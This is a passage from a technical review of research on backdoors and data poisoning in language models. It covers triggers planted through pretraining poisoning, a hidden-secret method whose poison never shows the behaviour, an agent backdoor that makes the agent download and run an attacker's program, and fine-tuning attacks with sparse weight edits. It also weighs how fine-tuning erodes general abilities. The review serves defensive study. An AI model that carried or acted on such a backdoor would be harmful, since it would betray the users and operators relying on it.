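Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, but checked their ordinary behaviour only by testing whether their text stayed coherent without the trigger. They report no benchmark scores for these models and trained no unpoisoned versions. Their best-known result therefore shows how little poisoned data an attacker needs, but gives almost no evidence of how much the backdoor harms general performance.

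In the more informative Pythia experiments, clean accuracy (the share of outputs that stay in English when there is no trigger) didn't change, but some phrases that resembled the trigger also made the model switch to German. Further training on clean data soon corrected most of these errors, as one would expect if clean examples repair the damage around a trigger.

Souly and colleagues also ran eight benchmarks on one poisoned Pythia model. They took the original model at step 142,000 of 143,000, trained it on five poisoned batches, and finished with 995 clean ones. The fully trained original is a good clean comparison because it continued from the same saved copy for the same number of steps. The poisoned model's scores differed from the original's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, with an average difference of −0.04. When they re-ran the tests on the original model, its score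 on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, was 1.5 points away from the published figure, a larger gap than any between the poisoned and original models. The result is reassuring, but it comes from a single model that was poisoned only after 99% of its training.

The Llama results are harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues compared the original chatbot with two versions fine-tuned on 1,000 examples each, 100 of which were poisoned for one version and none for the other. The first three rows show accuracy on science and common-sense questions. The last row shows how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

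| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest refusals | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Fine-tuning without poison lowered scores on the first three tests by an average of 35 points, and fine-tuning with poison lowered them by 19. The smaller drop doesn't show that the backdoor protected the model. Souly and colleagues think the poisoned set may have helped because it was more varied. They paired every poisoned example with an ordinary harmful request and a refusal, so the set without poison apparently lacked those refusals too. If so, the two models differed in more than the poison, and the scores don't isolate the backdoor's effect. Part of the loss also came from the answer format, because the fine-tuned models often wrote an explanation when the test required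 a letter.

Each test had only 100 questions, so the ten-point difference in refusals could be chance, but the 25-point difference on ARC-Easy is too large for that. The table shows that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can do far more damage than anything in the pre-training experiments, even when every example is clean.

### A secret that never appears in the training text

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. They intended this as a defence that would let the owner of a dataset test whether someone else's model had been trained on it. The model learns to answer a secret trigger, a prompt of 256 random tokens, with a random response of up to ten tokens, although neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training text.

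The method relies on the same averaging of changes described above. Bouaziz and colleagues first calculated how the weights of a clean model would change if it trained on the secret directly. They then searched for other sequences of tokens that would together change the weights in nearly the same direction. The measure they maximized was

cos(change from the secret, sum of changes from the poisoned texts)

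This equals 1 when the two directions are identical. Training a new model on the poisoned texts moves its weights toward those it would have had if it had been trained on the secret. The poisoned texts are nonsense to a human reader, and simple quality filters can catch them.

The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens. In the main tests, poison made up about 0.003% of the tokens. With five-token responses, the correct token was among the model's 20 most likely choices 20% of the time for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest, compared with 0.04% by chance. This is strong evidence that the models had learned something about the secret, but requiring them to write the response would be a stricter test.

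The attack's success also seemed to depend on the amount of poison rather than its share of the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues doubled the data from 5 to 10 and then 20 billion tokens and halved the poisoning rate each time, which kept the amount of poison constant. Accuracy on a single secret was 25%, 25% and 20%, respectively.

To check for side effects, they compared nine poisoned models with three clean ones of the same sizes on six benchmarks, and concluded that there was no significant difference. The averages support this, since each poisoned model's average was between 0.5 points below and 0.4 points above that of the clean model of its size. But some of the benchmarks were too hard for these small models to reveal a loss. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, every model scored between 23.9% and 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so poisoning couldn't have lowered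 the scores much.

Poisoned models scored slightly lower on average than clean ones on the three benchmarks where the models did better than guessing. These were ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. In 27 comparisons between a poisoned model and its clean counterpart, the poisoned model scored lower in 20, the same in five and higher in two, with an average difference of −0.3 points. The poison may have caused a very small loss, which gains on MMLU then hid in the overall average. Alternatively, the clean models may have been lucky. Each clean model is compared with three poisoned ones, so a single good clean run would make all three look worse.

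*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a related method on image classifiers, slightly editing 100 of 45,000 training images to change a model's answer on one chosen test image. Across 2,000 attempts, the share in which the model gave the attacker's answer rose from 10% to 37%. The method had weaker effects in small language models. The attack uses no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but it adds to the evidence that poisoned data doesn't have to contain the behaviour it produces.

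### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour than producing gibberish or switching to German. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name.

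The poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, and all later training was clean. Some poisoned documents were sample conversations that showed the behaviour. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, which usually worked better. With the prose documents, the largest model ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the file path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string instead of the file path, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

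This study has the most complete comparison of ordinary performance in pre-training, because Hu and colleagues trained an unpoisoned model at every size. After pre-training, the poisoned models' average score on five benchmarks was within one point of the clean model's. At 4 billion parameters, it was 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the later training, the 4-billion-parameter agents poisoned with ordinary prose chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. On test prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

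The pre-training average covers two triggers, two kinds of document and three runs of each, and the agent figures also combine both triggers. Combining results this way could hide severe damage to a single model. There was only one clean model per size, so the normal variation between clean runs is unknown.

### How large a loss could go unnoticed

Even a perfect matched clean model can't reveal a loss smaller than the noise in the test. When two models answer the same n questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly

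√(d/n)

where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d is 10% and there are 1,000 questions, the standard error is one percentage point, and a true loss of less than about two points could easily pass for chance. With 100 questions, the limit is more than six points. Differences between training runs add further noise.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Bouaziz and colleagues, together with the Pythia comparison, therefore suggest that a general loss of several points is unlikely, but a loss of half a point could have gone undetected in all of them. Most of the benchmarks consist of short English questions with a fixed set of answers, so they don't test translation, long pieces of writing or most kinds of programming. The published results are accuracy scores, which can't show how many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from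 wrong to right.

### Larger models and more complex behaviour

The largest models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters, but Souly and colleagues measured only the attack's success on them and ran no benchmarks. The evidence on side effects in pre-training therefore stops at about 7 billion parameters. Larger models probably have more spare capacity, which is a reason to expect smaller side effects, but nobody tested this in these studies.

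Developers train commercial models on trillions of tokens. If 250 documents were still enough to plant a backdoor in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000004% of it. Such a small amount of text could hardly reduce what the model learns from the rest, so any drop in general performance would have to come from the backdoor interfering with other abilities. But 10 trillion tokens is almost 40 times the largest dataset Souly and colleagues used, and they didn't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

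Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more poison. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' lowest rate, 0.0005%, was 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those 250 documents. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter agent still ran the attacker's command on some prompts, but this is much weaker evidence than a backdoor that works reliably at every model size.

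## How ordinary task-specific training affects a model's other abilities

In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples lowered scores on three tests by an average of 35 points. An attacker who plants a backdoor through fine-tuning can cause the same kind of loss, even if the backdoor itself does no harm. Judging the backdoor's own effect therefore requires a rough estimate of how much ordinary fine-tuning lowers scores. Published figures range from a loss of about 1% of answers to an average fall of 33 percentage points, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers trained and tested the models.

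### How a model can lose an ability

The oldest explanation is that training overwrites weights that other tasks need. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount Δ. The error on an older task then changes by roughly

g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the slope of the older task's error, and H measures how sharply that error curves in each direction. If earlier training brought the error close to its minimum, g is near zero and the second term accounts for most of the increase in error. That term grows with the square of the distance, so moving the weights twice as far in the same direction raises the error about four times as much. The term is close to zero in directions the older task doesn't use, which resemble the unused directions that let a model learn a backdoor without losing ordinary accuracy in Manoj and Blum's theory.

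Another possibility is that the ability survives but the model misjudges what the prompt is asking for. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning skews this judgement and doesn't erase abilities. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a formula that makes the difference clear:

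P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt)

The sum is over all the tasks the model knows. Overwriting damages the first factor, the skill itself. Misreading the prompt changes only the second factor, so a model trained only on law may treat a cooking question as a legal one.

A model can also over-learn the form of the training answers. Tang, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. When the input was "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model returned a carbohydrate value. Across the three models, the share of non-food prompts recognized as unrelated to food fell from 98.8% to 22.6% after fine-tuning.

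### Telling the explanations apart

When someone described a meal in another language and asked for a reply in that language, the original nutrition models complied 77.3% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 1.9%. Yet fine-tuning reduced the average error in their estimates for these meals from 85.6 to 59.6. The training had evidently changed how the models replied but left much of their ability to interpret other languages intact.

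A more direct test is to change the prompt without changing the weights. If the score recovers, the ability is still in the weights. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models that had received extra training on code. With a plain chat prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. A model might answer a question about US presidents and then continue into code, which made its answer hard to extract. The apparent forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples of the expected format.

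Comparing tests that require writing with tests that don't is also informative. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 narrow datasets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples each and ran 15 general tests. In 12 of the tests, the evaluation compares the probabilities that the model assigns to listed answers, so the model writes nothing. In the other three, it has to write out a solution to a maths problem (MATH) or a short program (HumanEval and MBPP). These are the scores for Qwen, with the 12 tests averaged:

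| Fine-tuning data | 12 tests with listed answers | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.8 | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Classifying contract clauses | 61.3 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| Classifying voice commands | 57.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Questions that need reasoning about a passage | 66.9 | 33.4 | 51.8 | 58.8 |

A model that has learned to answer everything with one of seven command labels will probably answer a programming problem with one too, which would explain the zeros. Its scores on the other 12 tests fell much less, which suggests that it kept most of its knowledge. But brief training answers can't fully explain the losses. The passage questions also have brief answers, and after training on them Qwen kept most of its ability at maths, while Llama's MATH score fell from 19.9 to 0.

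Tang, Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the models without changing their fine-tuned weights. They attached a small side network that reads the model's internal states and adds a correction just before the output. A second network, trained on repairs to models fine-tuned on nine other datasets, generated this side network without any training on the damaged model. With the correction, the Qwen model trained on voice commands went from 0 to 35.8 on MATH and from 1.8 to 36.0 on HumanEval. The side network has about 10 million parameters, or 0.13% of the model's total. That seems too few to solve maths problems without the main model, so most of the ability must have survived in the fine-tuned weights.

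The main result of *HyperRepair* is that repaired models reach 93.4% of the original models' average score, but the fine-tuned models were already at about 82% before repair. Across the six models in the main comparison, the average was 60.2 before fine-tuning, 49.6 after it and 56.2 after repair, so the repair made up a little over 60% of the loss. Some of the gain was new learning, because the side networks had trained on labeled examples from the same kinds of test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the repaired contract model scored 65.4, well above the original's 51.4.

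Some damage looks more like overwriting. After training on contract clauses, Llama's score on MMLU fell from 64.0 to 28.1, close to the 25 expected from guessing, even though the test requires no writing. The repair raised it only to 28.4. The knowledge may still be there in a form that the repair couldn't reach, but the experiment doesn't show this. Tang, Wang and colleagues also give an example of a reasoning error, in which a Qwen model fine-tuned on another set of spoken commands had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". It wrote out a solution in the usual way but allowed for the repeated E and not the repeated L, which doubled the answer. One chosen example is weak evidence, since a single answer can change for many reasons.

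### Counting lost and gained answers separately

Harmon and colleagues made the broadest survey of forgetting in models that people use. They tested almost 30 models before and after a stage of training, using 12 public benchmarks that they divided into nearly 100 subjects. They counted each answer that went from right to wrong as forgetting, and each that went from wrong to right as backward transfer.

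On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random. Since k − 1 random picks are wrong for every one that is right, the share of lucky answers before training is (1 − a₁)/(k − 1), where a₁ is the accuracy. A lucky answer counts as forgotten if the model gets the question wrong afterwards. With a₂ as the later accuracy, chance alone should therefore produce this much forgetting:

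(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

If accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80% to 70%, about 6.7% of the early answers were lucky guesses, and 30% of those, or 2% of all questions, should turn wrong by chance. If 10% of answers went from right to wrong, forgetting corrected for chance is 8%. The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula. Chance should produce as many gains as losses, so the difference between corrected losses and gains still equals the change in accuracy.

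The correction is probably too small because it treats lucky guesses as no more likely than other correct answers to become wrong later. But a model that didn't know an answer before training usually won't know it afterwards. If a model with 80% accuracy kept the same knowledge but guessed afresh on everything it didn't know, about 5% of its answers would go from right to wrong, and the formula would remove only 1.3 points of that. The error seems to be smaller in practice. INTELLECT-2, a model whose last stage of training apparently changed very little, shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains, which gives a rough idea of the noise for a model of that accuracy.

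Some of the corrected results, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Training stage | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | More pre-training, on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | More pre-training, on maths | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | Learning to follow instructions | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Learning to follow instructions | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| s1.1 7B | Small set of worked reasoning | 7.7 | 9.1 |
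| s1.1 32B | Small set of worked reasoning | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Large, broad reasoning set | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Large reasoning set, code only | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Large maths set | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder fell by only 1.4 points, but the model lost 7.6% of its answers. As with compression and the backdoored film-review classifiers, the average hides most of the change. Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting in widely used models is mostly low to moderate, and less than earlier research on sequential training suggests. The table supports this conclusion except for heavy training on a single subject.

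Losses were often greatest in a category called "culture", where the loss was 25.3% for Llama 3.1 Instruct. The category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so it is a limited measure of culture in general. Individual answers also showed that part of the loss in the code models came from formatting. Some models didn't answer with a letter when the options were numbers, and others put the answer inside a program.

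### Changes that tests of knowledge miss

A model can keep its knowledge and still become less useful. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured this in seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model on 60,000 examples, half legal or medical and half general, and tested it on 28 benchmarks of knowledge, languages, refusals, style, instruction following and tool use. They report each change as a percentage of the original score, so a fall from 70 to 63 is a 10% drop.

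Supervised fine-tuning on these examples reduced scores by 12.66% on average. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved by 0.4% on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% on a standard instruction-following test, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. Running only the two standard tests would have made the training look harmless. For the Llama models, the multilingual loss reached 29.4%.

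The largest changes were in behaviour. When a request left out some of the information needed, the Gemma models refused more often, and their tendency to comply fell by 54.9%. Their answers also became shorter, with the measure of length falling by 39.3%. Thede and colleagues include such changes in their average, though they note that some are matters of preference. A law firm, for example, might prefer shorter answers. The 12.66% average is therefore better read as a measure of how much the models changed, since only part of that change is lost ability.

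Tang, Hua and colleagues report the largest average loss in general ability scores, 33.2 percentage points. They collected 16 popular fine-tuned models, eight specialized in maths and eight in code, from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and added three nutrition models of their own. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on a maths competition from 11.3% to 56.0% and success on programming problems from 20.1% to 55.5%.

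That average weights 11 results equally. Two of them, the nutrition models' scores for recognizing non-food prompts and for replying in the right language, fell by more than 75 points each and come from only three models. Without those two, the average is 23.7 points. Six of the 11 results measure whether the model follows a request about the form of its answer or notices that a prompt is off-topic, abilities that training on a narrow set of answers would be expected to damage. Other abilities also declined. In the code models, accuracy on questions in a conversation fell from 95.9% to 62.2%, and on planning problems from 77.0% to 65.9%.

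Tang, Hua and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance by giving the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then wrote the final reply. Scores on general abilities came within 2.2 points of the original model's on average. The method is useful to anyone who has both models, but it isn't evidence that the fine-tuned weights still contain the missing abilities, because the original model supplies them.

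### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Because of the squared term in the formula above, training with a lower learning rate should do much less harm. *HyperRepair* cites a 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues for the finding that smaller learning rates reduce the damage. Researchers normally choose the learning rate and other settings that give the best score on the new task, but *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that pursuing the last gains in that score can cause severe forgetting. It also reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting when the settings are chosen partly for what the model retains.

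Souly and colleagues found that a lower learning rate also makes a backdoor harder to plant. An attacker who lowers the rate to protect a model's other abilities may therefore need more poisoned data.

How far the weights have to move also depends on where the model starts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models that had ordinary pre-training with models whose pre-training data included a small share of specialized text, 2% in the main example. After 200 billion tokens of pre-training, both predicted general text about equally well. When both were later fine-tuned on the same specialized subject, the models with ordinary pre-training needed more aggressive fine-tuning to catch up, and so forgot more general knowledge. An attacker who poisons a public model usually can't add specialized text to the pre-training data, because pre-training is already over.

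The amount of training data matters less than one might expect. The small reasoning sets in Harmon and colleagues' survey did little harm, especially to large models, but in *HyperRepair* 4,000 voice commands were enough to wipe out Qwen's scores on written tests. The reasoning sets train a model to write long explanations, which a chat model already does, whereas the voice commands train it to give only a label. The breadth of the data seems to matter more than the amount. OpenThinker3 7B and the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model in the table both started from Qwen2.5 Instruct and trained on large datasets, and the one trained only on code lost about twice as many answers. These are finished models from different developers, though, so they also differed in other ways.

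Choosing training examples carefully may also help. In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models for one pass over medical, legal or financial questions and recorded the size of the gradient each example produced. They then kept the examples with the most typical gradients, leaving out those that were trivial or confusing. They report that training on 5% of the data, selected this way, gave better answers than training on all of it, with substantially less forgetting. Part of the benefit may come from changing the weights less, since a smaller dataset means fewer training steps for the same number of passes.

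Mixing general examples into the specialized training data does not reliably prevent damage to a model's other abilities. Half the examples in Thede and colleagues' main experiment were general, and the models still drifted by 12.66%. Replacing the legal data with Tulu 3, a large public collection of general instructions, reduced some losses and increased others. One likely reason is that the models hadn't originally learned from these general examples. Training a Llama model on answers from another source changes how it responds to everyday questions too. Examples of the model's own earlier behaviour should protect its abilities better, but *CapTrack* doesn't test that.

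Low-rank adapters limit the change in a different way. With this method, known as LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts only a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension r is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 64 gives about 524,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thede and colleagues found that lower ranks caused less forgetting but also less improvement on legal tasks. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones had the same trade-off. Adapters do not always prevent forgetting, since all the models in *HyperRepair*, including those whose scores on written tests fell to zero, were fine-tuned with adapters of rank 64.

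### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. Training a model on its own answers is called on-policy learning. It puts less pressure on the model to change how it generally responds, so the model might be expected to forget less.

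*CapTrack* seems to confirm this for the methods it compares. DPO reduced scores by 2.43% on average, compared with 12.66% for supervised fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues repeated the DPO training under matched conditions to check whether differences in the data explained the gap, and the loss was 2.71%. In a smaller experiment with reinforcement learning, average forgetting was about as low as with DPO, though some models got noticeably worse at following instructions and formats. After DPO, however, the Llama and Qwen models refused fewer unsafe requests.

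Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, reported supervised and reinforcement training together because they saw so little difference between them. In one pair of their models, the one trained with reinforcement learning lost more. That model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, lost 21.4% of its answers and gained 6.7%. R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which started from the same maths model but was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, lost 8.7% and gained 14.3%. Much of the first model's loss came from failing to follow the prompt's instructions and sometimes producing random text in several languages, so its training may have gone badly in that respect.

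*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* offers a way to reconcile these results. It compares supervised fine-tuning with a method in which the model learns from demonstrations through its own outputs. The two are highly competitive with each other when researchers tune both for retention as well as gain, and both forget severely when tuned for gain alone. If that holds more widely, DPO's advantage in *CapTrack* may depend less on whose answers the model learns from than on how far each method moved the weights. Thede and colleagues used one fixed configuration for all their models, which keeps the comparison clean but can't show how a gentler supervised run would have performed.

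Studies disagree on how model size affects forgetting. In Harmon and colleagues' survey, larger models usually forgot a little less, as with the two s1.1 models, but the survey also cites work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. *CapTrack* found no consistent trend.

### Why the losses differ so much

The main figures aren't in the same units, and the studies chose very different models and tests:

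| Study | Training | Emphasis of the tests | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon and colleagues | Many kinds, in released models | Multiple-choice questions, with instructions or examples showing the format | 1.3% to 28.8% of answers, before subtracting gains |
| Thede and colleagues | 60,000 examples, half general | Knowledge, languages, style, refusals and tools | 12.66% of the original score |
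| Tang, Wang and colleagues | About 4,000 examples of one narrow task | Listed answers, plus written maths and code | 10.5 points |
| Tang, Hua and colleagues | Specialized maths, code and nutrition models | Instruction following and question answering | 33.2 points |

Harmon and colleagues showed each model how to answer, which removes much of the drop in scores caused by wrongly formatted answers. Tang, Hua and colleagues were partly measuring whether a model follows the prompt's instructions, so their scores include all of that drop. Both studies include a 14-billion-parameter code model, apparently from the same Nemotron family. In Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, 14.9% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, a net fall of about 9 points. In Tang, Hua and colleagues' test of questions in a conversation, the score fell by 73.4 points.

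Both figures are correct, but they apply to different users. A user who can write a careful prompt is closer to the first situation, and one who types an ordinary question is closer to the second. Backdoor researchers therefore can't subtract a typical rate of forgetting from a damaged model's score, because there isn't one. Two harmless fine-tuning runs can differ by more than 20 points, while the backdoors from poisoned pre-training changed average benchmark scores by about a point or less. To isolate a backdoor's effect, researchers need to compare the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same data, learning rate and adapters, and test both with the same prompts.

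## Experiments that insert backdoors by fine-tuning on the target task

An attacker who fine-tunes a public model on poisoned examples teaches it the backdoor and the target task at the same time. Most studies of these attacks compare the finished model with the original, so they measure the combined effect of learning the backdoor and learning the task. Some studies found no loss on a test of general knowledge, but in one experiment a model's translation score fell by more than half.

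### What a backdoor must preserve in a general-purpose model

Early research on language-model backdoors mostly dealt with classifiers that perform a single task. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning in models that can perform many tasks. In in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern. For example, a prompt might contain two film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative", then a third review with no label. The attacker can't know how users will word their prompts or what else they will use the model for.

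Kandpal and colleagues therefore set three requirements, which a backdoored model should meet for any reasonable wording of the prompt:

- **Attack success:** on target-task inputs with the trigger, the model gives the attacker's label with probability close to 1.
- **Clean accuracy:** on target-task inputs without the trigger, the model is at least as accurate as the original.
- **Auxiliary-task performance:** on other tasks, the model's average score is at least as high as the original's.

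The user in *BadNets* checks only the accuracy of a single classifier, so that paper has no equivalent of the requirement about other tasks. The formula for that requirement covers only inputs without the trigger, so it wouldn't cover abnormal output when the trigger appears in, say, a text to be translated.

To plant a backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples from the target task. They minimized

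L(θ′) = average of −log P(y | x; θ′) + λ‖θ′ − θ‖

where θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the new ones. The label y is the correct one for a clean example and the attacker's for a triggered one. The second term is a penalty proportional to the distance between the new weights and the original ones, and λ sets its strength.

This penalty treats all directions alike, even though a short move in a direction that translation relies on can do more harm than a long move in one it doesn't use. Kandpal and colleagues showed that the penalty helped the backdoor work across different prompts, but they measured only attack success in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether the penalty protected other abilities.

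### Losses in models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters

The main experiments used three models and four target tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, and sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Kandpal and colleagues tested each of the 12 backdoored models on the other three classification tasks and on German-to-English translation. The test prompts differed from the ones used in training.

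They concluded that most models kept at least 75% of the original's performance on auxiliary tasks. Their scores support this, as seven of the 12 models stayed above that level on every auxiliary task. Nine of the 48 auxiliary scores fell below 75% of the original, and eight of those came from the largest model. The averages below come from their published scores. Translation is measured in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

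| Parameters | Average change on other classification tasks | Average change in translation | Scores below 75% of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | −0.1 points | −2.7 BLEU | 1 of 16 |
| 2.7 billion | +3.9 points | −2.8 BLEU | 0 of 16 |
| 6 billion | −10.4 points | −10.7 BLEU | 8 of 16 |

The worst case was the sentiment backdoor in the largest model. The model's translation score fell from 28.5 to 11.8, and its accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60%. Its clean accuracy on sentiment fell only from 92% to 91%, so a user who tested only sentiment would have seen no reason for concern.

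A model can also stay above the 75% level despite a serious loss. In two of the 2.7-billion-parameter models, accuracy on sentiment fell from 66% to 52%, which is 79% of the original score. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, so these models had lost almost all of their ability to classify sentiment.

The largest model suffered most, which is surprising because larger models should have more spare capacity. One likely reason is that it started with higher scores. The original 2.7-billion-parameter model sorted only 18% of questions correctly, about what guessing among six labels would give. Training on any classification task could teach such a model to answer with one of the listed labels, which would raise its scores on other classification tasks. That doesn't help with translation, and translation scores fell in 11 of the 12 models. Size also wasn't the only difference, since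 the largest model was from the GPT-J family and the other two were GPT-Neo models.

The changes in general performance more likely came from ordinary task training than from the backdoors. In the 2.7-billion-parameter models, the sentiment backdoor worked on 99% of triggered inputs, the question backdoor on 37% and the encyclopedia backdoor on 9%. Yet accuracy on news rose by 12 to 14 points in all three models, and translation fell by 1.4 to 2.6 BLEU. If the backdoors had caused these changes, the changes should have been smaller where the backdoor hardly worked. This evidence is weak, though, because a backdoor that failed on new prompts may still have worked on the prompt format used in training.

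Kandpal and colleagues found that attack success rose with clean accuracy across different prompt wordings. Users who get poor results from a model often try other prompts, which could therefore make the backdoor more effective. In the 6-billion-parameter model, the sentiment backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 prompts not used in training.

### Changing fewer weights

The penalty in Kandpal and colleagues' attack limits the total distance but lets every weight move a little. In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang and colleagues limited how many weights could change, with the aim of keeping individual answers the same. One of their methods minimizes

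L(w) + λ‖w − w₀‖₁

where w₀ stands for the original weights and ‖w − w₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. After each training step, the method moves every weight back toward its original value by λ times the learning rate. A weight that is closer than that to its original value returns to it exactly, so many weights end up unchanged.

The method that performed best overall starts with all the weights free to change. At regular intervals, it picks out those that have moved least, resets them to their original values and freezes them, until only a chosen number are still free. As described earlier, it needed only 1,000 weights for the film-review classifier. These are the results on SST-2, the other sentiment dataset, where the original model's accuracy was 92.03%:

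| Method | Weights changed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 110 million | 90.14% | 100% | 0.511 |
| Random choice of weights | 1 million | 91.97% | 100% | 0.818 |
| Random choice of weights | 100,000 | 84.40% | 68.24% | 0.434 |
| Penalty on absolute changes | 22 million | 92.09% | 92.34% | 0.984 |
| Gradual freezing | 1,000 | 92.09% | 99.55% | 0.920 |

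By the formula given earlier, gradual freezing reduces the share of answers that change between right and wrong from about 8% to 1.2%. Choosing 1,000 weights well worked far better than choosing 100,000 at random.

Zhang and colleagues supported their approach with a theorem about the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. If it has d weights and m of them may change, the VC dimension of the classifiers it can become lies between m and

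2(m + 1) log₂(ed/(m + 1))

where e is about 2.718. Fewer free weights therefore leave less room for unexpected behaviour. But the number of changed weights can't be the whole explanation. The penalty on absolute changes gave the highest consistency in the table while altering 22 million weights, presumably because it kept most of the changes small. Its backdoor was also weaker, so some of that consistency may reflect a less complete attack.

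Changing three of the 11 million weights in an image classifier gave an attack success rate of 95.51%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.87% to 91.47% and consistency was only 0.683. With 500 weights changed, accuracy was 94.01% and consistency rose to 0.819. Limiting the number of changed weights too tightly can therefore increase side effects, because the few available weights have to change in ways that also affect ordinary images.

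The method helped less with a model that writes text. Zhang and colleagues trained a dialogue system to answer "And also with you" whenever a user wrote "May the force be with you". They meant this as a harmless hidden greeting, but it works the same way as a backdoor. They measured the quality of individual replies before and after training using BLEU. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.157 with ordinary training and 0.330 when only 5 million of the system's 22 million weights could change. A good reply gets a lower BLEU score if its wording differs from the reference, so these low correlations don't necessarily mean that the replies got worse. Human ratings of fluency and relevance changed little.

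### Holding the scores in place

An attacker can also aim directly at what the model does with clean inputs. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang and colleagues proposed logit anchoring, which penalizes any change in the scores on clean examples:

anchoring loss = Σ (sᵢ* − sᵢ)²

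Here sᵢ is the original model's score for class i and sᵢ* is the backdoored model's. The full training objective is

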